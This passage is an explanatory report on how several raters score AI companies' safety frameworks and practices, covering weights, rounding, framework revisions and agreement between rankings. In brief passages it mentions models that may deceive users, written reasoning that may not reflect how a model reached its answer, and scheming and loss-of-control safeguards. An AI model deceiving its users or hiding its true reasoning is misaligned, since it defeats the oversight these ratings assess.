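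| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
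| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| *Median* | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension, and eight of the twelve scored 20% or less overall. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, came third.

The last row gives the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any rated company on each criterion. For governance, it would combine practices such as Microsoft's named owners for each risk, G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's safety committee on the board, and Anthropic's protections for staff who report breaches. It would score 75%, 55 points above the median. The ceiling is 33 points above the median for treatment, 31 for identification, and 22 for analysis and evaluation.

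Stelling and colleagues suggest a reason for the pattern. Banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to organise risk committees and internal audits, so AI companies could adopt these practices now, but methods for estimating the risk from an AI model may not exist yet. The scores fit this explanation. All twelve companies scored 0% for expressing a risk tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability, whereas several governance practices are well developed at one or two companies and missing at the rest. For example, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%, but Anthropic scored 75%.

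The overall ceiling of 54% is three times the median. This is good evidence that companies could write stronger commitments, since each one already appears in some company's framework, but weaker evidence that one company could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as the leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Companies outside this group may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

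The calculation also pushes the ceiling up because it takes the highest of twelve judgments on each criterion. One overly generous score raises the ceiling, while an overly harsh one usually has no effect.

Companies scored worst on looking for unknown risks. Nine of the twelve scored 0% for doing this before release, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored 10% or less. These three mention that testing may turn up new risks, but none describes a process designed to find them. Companies can commit to such a process. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, included a dedicated workstream for identifying new categories of risk. The peer ceiling counts only current frameworks, so it stands at 10%. Meta does better on looking for risks after release. It plans regular exercises with experts to identify new threats and says it would design tests for them.

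The risk tolerances in all the frameworks are vague. The highest score across the criteria for setting one is Meta's 22%. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would consider unacceptable. No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting no more than 1% of attacks get past a model's refusals. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether a company has met its own standard.

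The median score for safeguards against loss of control is 6%. Companies mostly describe research they intend to do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect reasonable uncertainty, since researchers haven't settled what would work.

### Why "may consider" scores below "will"

Discretionary language is wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" that leaves a company free not to act. SaferAI scores it lower than a firm commitment because one purpose of a framework is to state, before a danger appears, what a company will do, while staff, regulators and the public can still examine the plan. If a company releases a model without having outsiders test its safeguards, anyone can point to a breach if the framework said the company "will" have them tested, but not if it said the company "may".

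Such wording often covers the most important decisions. G42 would seek outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". Google DeepMind describes safeguards that it "may include" once a model crosses a misuse threshold. OpenAI's framework leaves all final decisions to the company's leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

Companies also leave themselves flexibility by measuring risk against their competitors. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk their models add to what competitors' models already pose. In version 2.2 of its framework, for example, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones.

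Stelling and colleagues warn that when one company lowers its standards under such a clause, it lowers the baseline for the others. They also give the opposing argument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

SaferAI's treatment of discretionary language is sometimes hard to follow. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" when a model reaches its Critical level, while xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". SaferAI gave both companies 50% on the criterion for halting development. It faulted OpenAI for not addressing whether it would withdraw models already in use, so a firm but incomplete promise received the same score as a heavily hedged one.

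### What changed when companies revised their frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions during SaferAI's assessment, and SaferAI scored them again. Several changes replaced firm or specific wording with something looser.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Commits to having outsiders test its safeguards | "May" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications |
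| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | "Will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough | "May" update it, if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research gives an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
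| Google DeepMind | Names three internal councils that oversee the framework | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

These changes lowered both companies' scores on the relevant criteria but would barely affect an overall score, so a reader has to look at the individual criteria to see a framework weakening. Stelling and colleagues record lower scores for Google DeepMind on criteria that together carry about 7% of the total weight. If each of those scores had dropped from 50% to 25%, the company's overall score would have fallen by less than two points.

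Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a company had learned that an earlier commitment was badly designed or wanted more freedom. By contrast, they note that Anthropic published extensive reasoning for version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, including for its decision to drop the promise to pause unilaterally. That version appeared too late for the study, so Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2.

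Grades from another rater, the Future of Life Institute, give some idea of how the frameworks have changed since. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, raised Anthropic to B- and Meta to C-, lowered Google DeepMind to C and xAI to D, and left OpenAI unchanged. The institute has its own four indicators for frameworks, so these grades can't be used to update SaferAI's percentages. A small change in a grade could also reflect stricter or more lenient marking. But Anthropic's grade rose after it dropped its pause commitment, so a framework can lose a prominent promise and still get a higher grade.

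### The case for scoring only the text, and the objections

SaferAI based its 2024 ratings on everything companies had made public, including system cards and research papers. In the next round it considered only their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. First, a framework is a formal, continuing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. Anthropic, for example, published research in 2022 on open-ended testing for unknown harms, but its framework doesn't mention the practice, and an outsider can't tell whether it continued. Second, large companies publish far more than small ones, so counting everything would favour them. Third, system cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company.

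These are good reasons, but the narrower scope also creates some unfairness. METR observes that some frameworks, such as NVIDIA's and Cohere's, don't focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere came last overall but had the highest score of any company, 75%, for ranking risks by likelihood and severity. A company will also score badly if it leaves strong precautions out of its framework, and it can score well even if it ignores the framework in practice. Stelling and colleagues reply to part of this by saying they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly.

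A more serious objection, which Stelling and colleagues raise themselves, is that the criteria measure whether a commitment exists and how detailed it is, but not whether it is any good. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a safer plan. A company could score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model, or for hiring auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues answer that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards work, which they don't have. They claim that closing the gap between the median and the peer ceiling could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk.

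Others might object that a young industry shouldn't be judged by the standards of nuclear power and aviation, which took decades to develop, largely by learning from accidents. Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately chose a demanding benchmark and that low scores may be natural at this stage. They expect regulators, investors and the public to want the same kind of assurance from AI companies as they get from other dangerous industries. They also argue that AI companies may need to plan further ahead than those industries did, because some accidents could be irreversible and leave no chance to learn. The peer ceiling also partly answers the objection, since it compares companies with one another, but it doesn't help where the whole industry scores close to zero. A low score in those areas may mean that companies have neglected something, or that nobody yet knows how to do it.

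How much the low scores matter also depends on what frameworks are for. If a company uses its framework mainly to develop its own thinking, flexible wording is sensible, because the company can't know which safeguards will suit a model it hasn't built. Stelling and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky's argument that overly rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of risk. But if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to its framework, flexible wording undermines that purpose. Stelling and colleagues don't choose between these uses, but they conclude that current frameworks are better suited to developing a company's own thinking.

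SB 53 has since moved California towards the second use. A developer that changes "may" to "will" in its framework raises its SaferAI score, but also its exposure to fines. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments can create liability, but argue that this is part of the accountability that frameworks are meant to provide.

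## Grading whole companies

The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, gives each AI company an overall letter grade. The grade is based on the company's safety frameworks and system cards, its models' behavior in tests, reported harms from those models, its treatment of staff who raise concerns, and what it tells lawmakers about regulation. The fourth edition, dated Summer 2026, covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese developers Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Europe's Mistral.

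The Future of Life Institute chose these nine companies mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard. It also wanted at least one company from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in frontier research.

### What the reviewers see and do

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

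| Domain | Indicators | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | How the company tests its flagship model for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders take part |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, reported incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | SaferAI's four dimensions: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
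| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing |
| Information sharing | 10 | Technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

For each indicator, an evidence sheet compares what the staff found about every company. The evidence runs to June 3, 2026, and includes company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and survey replies from five of the nine companies. The sheets also summarise the relevant American, European and Chinese rules. Chinese companies make fewer voluntary pledges, partly because they follow government standards, and the institute wanted reviewers to consider that when judging them.

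Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, director of an AI governance programme at Oxford; and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer grades only the domains in their own field. They give each company one letter grade per domain and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

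The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It publishes the evidence sheets and some of the reviewers' comments, but keeps their individual grades confidential.

### One indicator, from evidence to grade

One of the six risk assessment indicators covers human uplift trials. In these trials, researchers give some people an AI model and others only ordinary tools such as web search, then compare how well each group performs a task that could lead to serious harm. The trials measure whether a model helps people do the task, which a test of the model's knowledge can't measure.

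The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial for any of the nine flagship models. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6 but none for its successor, Opus 4.7. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since the system card for GPT-5. Google DeepMind reported none for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although an outside group, Panoplia Laboratories, had run a randomised laboratory trial that included the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The institute listed the other six companies as "Not Mentioned".

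The Panoplia trial also appears on a different sheet, which lists its preliminary results among Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities. A reviewer could therefore credit the company for the trial under one indicator and mark the company down under another for not having a newer trial.

Reviewers then grade the domain as a whole. An A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The scale has no specific criterion for uplift trials, so each reviewer has to decide how much their absence matters relative to the other five indicators. One of those five, independent review of a company's safety evaluations, is also marked "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, so the differences between companies must come mostly from the remaining four.

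Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D- and the other four companies an F. The institute lists uplift trials as one of three things missing at nearly every company, and one reviewer called their absence "a big threat vector".

Nobody outside the panel can tell how much that gap lowered a company's grade. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from a B in the previous edition, Winter 2025, but this may not be a penalty for dropping the trials. In that edition, the Future of Life Institute had already criticised Anthropic for not running one in the company's latest round of assessments, and the panel still gave it a B. Other evidence, a change of reviewers or stricter marking could each explain the lower grade.

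### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
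| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The largest gap between adjacent companies in the ranking is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. The top three companies each got their best score in information sharing, which mostly covers openness rather than the strength of their precautions.

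Every company's lowest grade, or joint lowest, is for existential safety. The D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI is a slight improvement on the two 2025 editions, in which no company scored above a D in this category. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies, which they placed above the rest because of their research and their support for outside researchers. OpenAI, for example, committed $7.5 million to an independent alignment research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. None of the nine companies has published a numerical estimate of how likely its methods for controlling advanced AI are to fail.

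Some reviewers also doubted the research itself. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may reveal that a model is deceiving its users, but one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". Another was sceptical of monitoring a model's written reasoning, because the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The standard in this domain is that companies should ideally have research agendas "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" for superintelligent AI very soon. It may be impossible for anyone to write such an agenda today. The institute argues that a company's plans should match the risks it acknowledges while building these systems, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't excuse the lack of a plan. That is a reasonable basis for a low grade, but it makes the grade poor at telling companies apart. For example, Meta and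 Mistral both received an F, even though Meta has added loss of control to its safety framework while Mistral's leaders have consistently played down frontier risks.

### What the letters leave out

Averaging the six letters printed for Anthropic doesn't produce its published score:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66. The institute averages the domain scores before turning them into letters, and each letter covers a range. A domain score of 2.65 appears as a C+, which a reader would convert back to 2.3. Letters are least precise at the bottom of the scale, where an F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Mistral's letters average 0.12, about a third of its actual score.

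The published results also show that the institute rounds down. A company gets the highest letter whose value it has reached, even if its score is closer to the next letter up. Rounding to the nearest letter would give Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-, and only Mistral would get an F. The institute stresses that no company scored above a C+ and that three failed. Both statements depend on the rounding rule, although the underlying scores are low either way.

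A small drop in score can lower a company's letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.31 in Winter 2025 and got a C+, which begins at 2.3. In Summer 2026 it scored 2.28, a drop of 0.03 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and the scorecard gave it a C. The Summer 2026 report is inconsistent about this grade, because the text beneath the results heading gives "C+, 2.28".

A single reviewer could account for a difference that small. If three people graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B- instead of a C+, the domain score would have risen by 0.13 and the overall score by 0.02, about the amount by which OpenAI missed. In Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute required at least three reviewers per domain. It did not state a minimum in its account of the Summer 2026 grading.

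The same three companies have led the last three editions. Their overall scores barely changed between the last two editions, although several of their domain grades changed.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Domains that rose | Domains that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | Current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance | Risk assessment, information sharing |
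| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | Current harms, existential safety | Risk assessment, governance, information sharing |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | Information sharing | Safety frameworks |

Google DeepMind's actual score fell by 0.07, although the average of its letter grades rose by 0.07. Its grade for information sharing rose from C to B-, which was a bigger change than its drop from C+ to C for safety frameworks, and its four other grades stayed the same. Smaller declines within the other domains must have outweighed the gain.

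Scores changed more among the lower-ranked companies. Meta's rose from 1.10 to 1.32, xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and DeepSeek's fell from 1.02 to 0.47. Changes of this size are harder to attribute to one reviewer, but they don't necessarily mean that the companies behaved differently. In Winter 2025 the panel gave DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud a D for risk assessment, while the institute was advising both to start publishing basic model evaluations. Six months later there was still almost nothing to assess, and both got an F, so the panel seems to have become stricter about the same lack of disclosure.

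Two of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had also left the panel, and Trager had joined. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms domain. Small grade changes between editions are therefore weak evidence of progress or decline.

### AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by one person

Zach Stein-Perlman also graded whole companies in his project AI Lab Watch, but he did the scoring alone and fixed the weights in advance. He listed actions that he thought AI companies should take to avert catastrophe, weighted each by importance, and scored each company as a percentage of the total. For example, a company that had done half of an action worth 10% of the total would gain five percentage points.

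Stein-Perlman graded companies against what he thought was necessary, because comparing them with competitors can make the best company in a careless industry look safe. A percentage also shows how far a company falls short, since one that scores 30% has most of the work left to do even if it ranks first. The AI Safety Index uses absolute standards too, but a C+ sounds like a mediocre pass, and its letter grades don't show how far a company is from doing enough.

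The scorecard's weakness is that one person judged what was "necessary." Someone who expects catastrophe to come from stolen models would weight security more heavily than someone who expects it to come from models that deceive their developers. But readers can see the weights and try different ones.

The AI Safety Index weights its six domains equally but leaves the weighting within each domain to individual reviewers. If existential safety counted for half of the total rather than a sixth, Anthropic's published letter grades would average 2.05 instead of 2.55.

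The Future of Life Institute uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research in its existential safety domain, adding work published since Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. If the two projects agree on that subject, their agreement is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

### What judgment adds, and what outsiders can't check

Expert judgment helps most when formal measures miss something important. Google DeepMind and xAI had identical average scores on three of the four benchmark indicators for current harms, and xAI did better on the fourth. A rubric that relied on benchmarks would have put xAI slightly ahead, but the panel gave Google DeepMind a C and xAI an F. Reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to make nude images of others, including minors.

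Reviewers thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other attempts to suppress dissent. A rater that scores only documents would have credited the policy and missed this behavior.

A rubric could also include incidents and retaliation, but its author would have to decide beforehand how many points to deduct for a scandal and whether a lawsuit counts as much as a proven harm. The panel faced that problem with Google DeepMind, which reviewers criticised over lawsuits linking chatbots to deaths and self-harm. They evidently treated xAI's record as much worse. Many people would agree, but the published material doesn't show how the reviewers compared the two.

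Readers can check the report's evidence for errors, but they can't check its grades in the same way. The evidence contains at least one apparent error. Google DeepMind's average on AIR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, is listed as 0.77, but the four category scores below it are all between 0.81 and 0.85. That is impossible if 0.77 is an average of the tests in those categories.

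The institute doesn't publish each score with the reason for it, as SaferAI does, or report how often its graders agreed, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index team does. Because it averages the reviewers' grades, a C could mean that every reviewer chose a C, or that half chose an A and half an F. Reviewers' comments show that they sometimes disagreed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

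The choice of reviewers matters more when the panel is this small. It has seven members, about a third of the number that Alaga and colleagues preferred for a survey of experts. Some of them hold strong public views. David Krueger, for example, called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page for the index. He may well be right, but a panel with different views could give every company a higher grade without changing their order. The institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgments.

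Confidentiality may make it easier for AI researchers to fail a company, since its staff won't know who gave the grade. But the institute could publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming anyone, so that readers would know which results most of the panel supported.

The hidden weights matter especially for two of the information sharing indicators, which record whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could decline to endorse it and still be open about its models. Reviewers can give both indicators no weight, but they don't publish their weights, so a company with a low grade can't find out whether they did.

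## Why raters rank the same companies differently

SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind about equally, at 21% and 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's one-person scorecard, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference in rankings to what each rater counts. SaferAI scores only the commitments in a company's framework, and Meta's are more explicit than Google DeepMind's about how a model could lead to harm and how the company would monitor risks after release. For example, Meta describes a scenario in which AI breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and lists abilities that would make this possible. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters also count research and system cards, which can favour Google DeepMind.

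AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, so readers can check this explanation. The table uses the scores AI Lab Watch (2025) showed on July 13, 2025, when Google DeepMind scored 21%. The last column is the difference between the two companies' scores multiplied by the category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
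| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Preventing scheming by models | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

Risk assessment and safety research account for about 70% of the gap. SaferAI counts either one only if a framework commits the company to it, so the explanation is well supported.

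### Lessons from sustainability ratings

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99.

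Berg and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement:

- **Scope:** the agencies cover different subjects. One includes lobbying, for example, and another doesn't.
- **Measurement:** they assess the same subject differently. One judges how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, another by the number of labour lawsuits against it.
- **Weight:** they disagree about how much each subject should count.

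To separate these causes, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated each agency's average score for every company in each category. They then estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. Together, the category scores and estimated weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in ratings, depending on the agency.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Using the same weights would therefore have done little to bring the agencies' ratings closer together. The agencies even disagreed about matters of public record. Their scores for whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people had a correlation of 0.59.

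Some of the measurement disagreement came from a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category.

The percentages probably don't apply to AI. ESG agencies all claim to measure the same broad quality, whereas AI raters deliberately cover different things, so scope may matter more. But the three causes still help explain why two AI ratings differ.

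### Scope, measurement and weight in AI ratings

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mainly because their ratings differ in scope. A disagreement between SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute is harder to explain by scope, because the institute's reviewers grade frameworks on SaferAI's four dimensions.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave both companies' frameworks a D+, and the institute's panel has graded Google DeepMind's higher in both editions since. But SaferAI lowered several of Google DeepMind's scores when the company issued version 3.0 of its framework in 2025. The institute's panel may have given more credit for what the new version added, or may have marked differently.

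Different weights could also explain some of this disagreement. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, and Google DeepMind beats Meta on only one of them, risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. The institute's reviewers choose their own weights, so some of them may favor risk treatment in this way. But even a reviewer who looked only at risk treatment would find a seven-point gap in SaferAI's scores, which seems too small to justify the full letter grade between the companies in Winter 2025. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from differences in measurement.

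Category weights matter more for Meta and xAI. AI Lab Watch gave them identical scores in five of its seven categories. In the other two, Meta scored 28% for boosting safety research and xAI scored 0%, while xAI scored 28% for sharing information about risks and Meta scored 0%. Research counts for 14% of the total and information sharing for 8%, so Meta led overall, 5% to 3%. Swapping those two weights would put xAI ahead by the same margin.

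The AI Safety Index gives information sharing a sixth of the total score, about twice the weight it has at AI Lab Watch. xAI ranked above Meta in both 2025 editions of the Index, and in the Winter 2025 edition information sharing was the only domain in which xAI had a better letter grade than Meta.

Other rankings would stay the same under almost any weights. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic earned every point OpenAI did in the 2025 transparency index except two, one for a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws and one for a policy on keeping and deleting data. Since Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, Anthropic must have earned 13 points that OpenAI didn't. OpenAI would overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators counted for more than the other 13 combined.

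A halo effect is also possible, particularly in the AI Safety Index, where reviewers grade a company by name and may already have an opinion of it. In Winter 2025, Anthropic had the best or joint best letter grade in all six domains. That could be because reviewers thought well of the company in general, or because it was ahead in all of them. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't test either explanation. SaferAI's scores are more mixed, with OpenAI ahead of Anthropic on two of the four dimensions.

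### How closely the rankings agree

Five large American developers appear in all four ratings. The table gives each company's score, followed by its rank among these five.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 27% (1) | 2.67 (1) | 2.66 (1) | 46 (1) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 17% (3) | 2.31 (2) | 2.28 (2) | 35 (3) |
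| Meta | 21% (3) | 5% (4) | 1.10 (5) | 1.32 (4) | 31 (4) |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | 20% (4) | 21% (2) | 2.08 (3) | 2.01 (3) | 41 (2) |
| xAI | 16% (5) | 3% (5) | 1.17 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 14 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies, d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. With five companies, the bottom of the fraction is 5 × 24 = 120.

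SaferAI and the Winter 2025 Safety Index agree on Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's ranks differ by two places, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's by one each, so the squared differences are 4, 1 and 1:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) ÷ 120 = 0.7

In Summer 2026 the only difference from SaferAI is that Meta and Google DeepMind have swapped places:

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 120 = 0.9

These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because five companies can be put in only 120 different orders. Fourteen of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.7 with SaferAI's ranking, so a random order would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time. It would reach 0.9 about 4% of the time.

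Small differences in score can also change how closely rankings match. The correlation rose from 0.7 to 0.9 because Meta and xAI, which were only 0.07 points apart in Winter 2025, changed places. If SaferAI had scored Google DeepMind just above Meta instead of just below, its order would have matched the Summer 2026 order exactly.

The rise doesn't show that the two raters are converging, either, because it comes from comparing a newer edition of the Safety Index with the same SaferAI scores from 2025. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI updated those scores in July 2026.

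The transparency index ranks the companies in the same order as AI Lab Watch, although one measures openness and the other measures efforts to avert catastrophe. Its rank correlation is 0.7 with SaferAI, 0.8 with the Winter 2025 Safety Index and 0.9 with the Summer 2026 edition, which SaferAI matches equally closely. A high rank correlation is therefore poor evidence that two raters measure the same thing.

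AI raters also don't necessarily agree more than ESG agencies, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.54. Berg and colleagues calculated that figure from scores, not ranks, for hundreds of companies, many of which were probably much harder to tell apart than Anthropic and xAI.

Anthropic comes first in every column, and Meta and xAI never reach the top two. The order of Google DeepMind and OpenAI varies between ratings, as does the order of Meta and xAI.

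### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

Groups that rate AI developers share some of their evidence, so their agreement is more likely to come from one group's mistake than it would be if each had collected its own. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence behind its framework ratings, which the institute used to prepare material for its reviewers. The institute also builds on AI Lab Watch's research list.

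The institute's reviewers could catch SaferAI's misreading of a passage it had found in a framework. But if SaferAI had overlooked an important passage, the reviewers might never see it, and both raters would mark the company down because of the same omission. Their agreement would then look like confirmation.

The raters' evidence overlaps only partly. SaferAI's evidence is relevant to one of the Safety Index's six domains, and the research list is relevant to one of the four indicators in another domain. But all the raters depend heavily on what companies publish, so an inaccurate system card could mislead several of them at once.

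When SaferAI and the institute's panel reach different conclusions about Google DeepMind's framework from much of the same material, the reason is more likely a difference in judgment than missing information.

### Whether disagreement is a fault

When raters disagree, companies can cite the rating that flatters them. Meta could say that a detailed study scored its framework above Google DeepMind's, while Google DeepMind could say that AI Lab Watch scored it about four times as high as Meta. Both claims would be true, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

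Berg and colleagues also warn that conflicting ratings weaken a company's incentive to improve, because it can't tell which changes will count. Raters' advice to AI companies is usually compatible, since a company can make its framework firmer to satisfy SaferAI and also run more tests to satisfy AI Lab Watch. But sometimes the advice conflicts. The transparency index gives a point to companies that release their models' weights, while the Future of Life Institute advised Meta in Winter 2025 to be more cautious about releasing them. Both positions are reasonable, because releasing weights lets outsiders study a model but also makes misuse harder to prevent.

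Forcing raters to agree would have its own drawbacks. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, discourage research into better ones and give companies a single target to manipulate. Berg (2025), in a summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, favours standardising what companies disclose, but not how raters interpret it. He expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. Credit agencies can eventually check whether a borrower defaulted, but AI raters have no comparable check for catastrophic risk, since a company that has avoided disaster so far may have been careful or lucky.

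The raters' disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind is useful to readers who know what each rater counted. It suggests that Meta wrote somewhat more explicit commitments while Google DeepMind did much more testing and research, a difference that a single combined score would hide. Disagreement about the quality of the same framework is more troubling, because the raters are assessing nearly the same thing. Readers can look up why SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down, but they have too little of the panel's reasoning to judge which rater is more convincing.

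## Checking safety claims and promises against the published record

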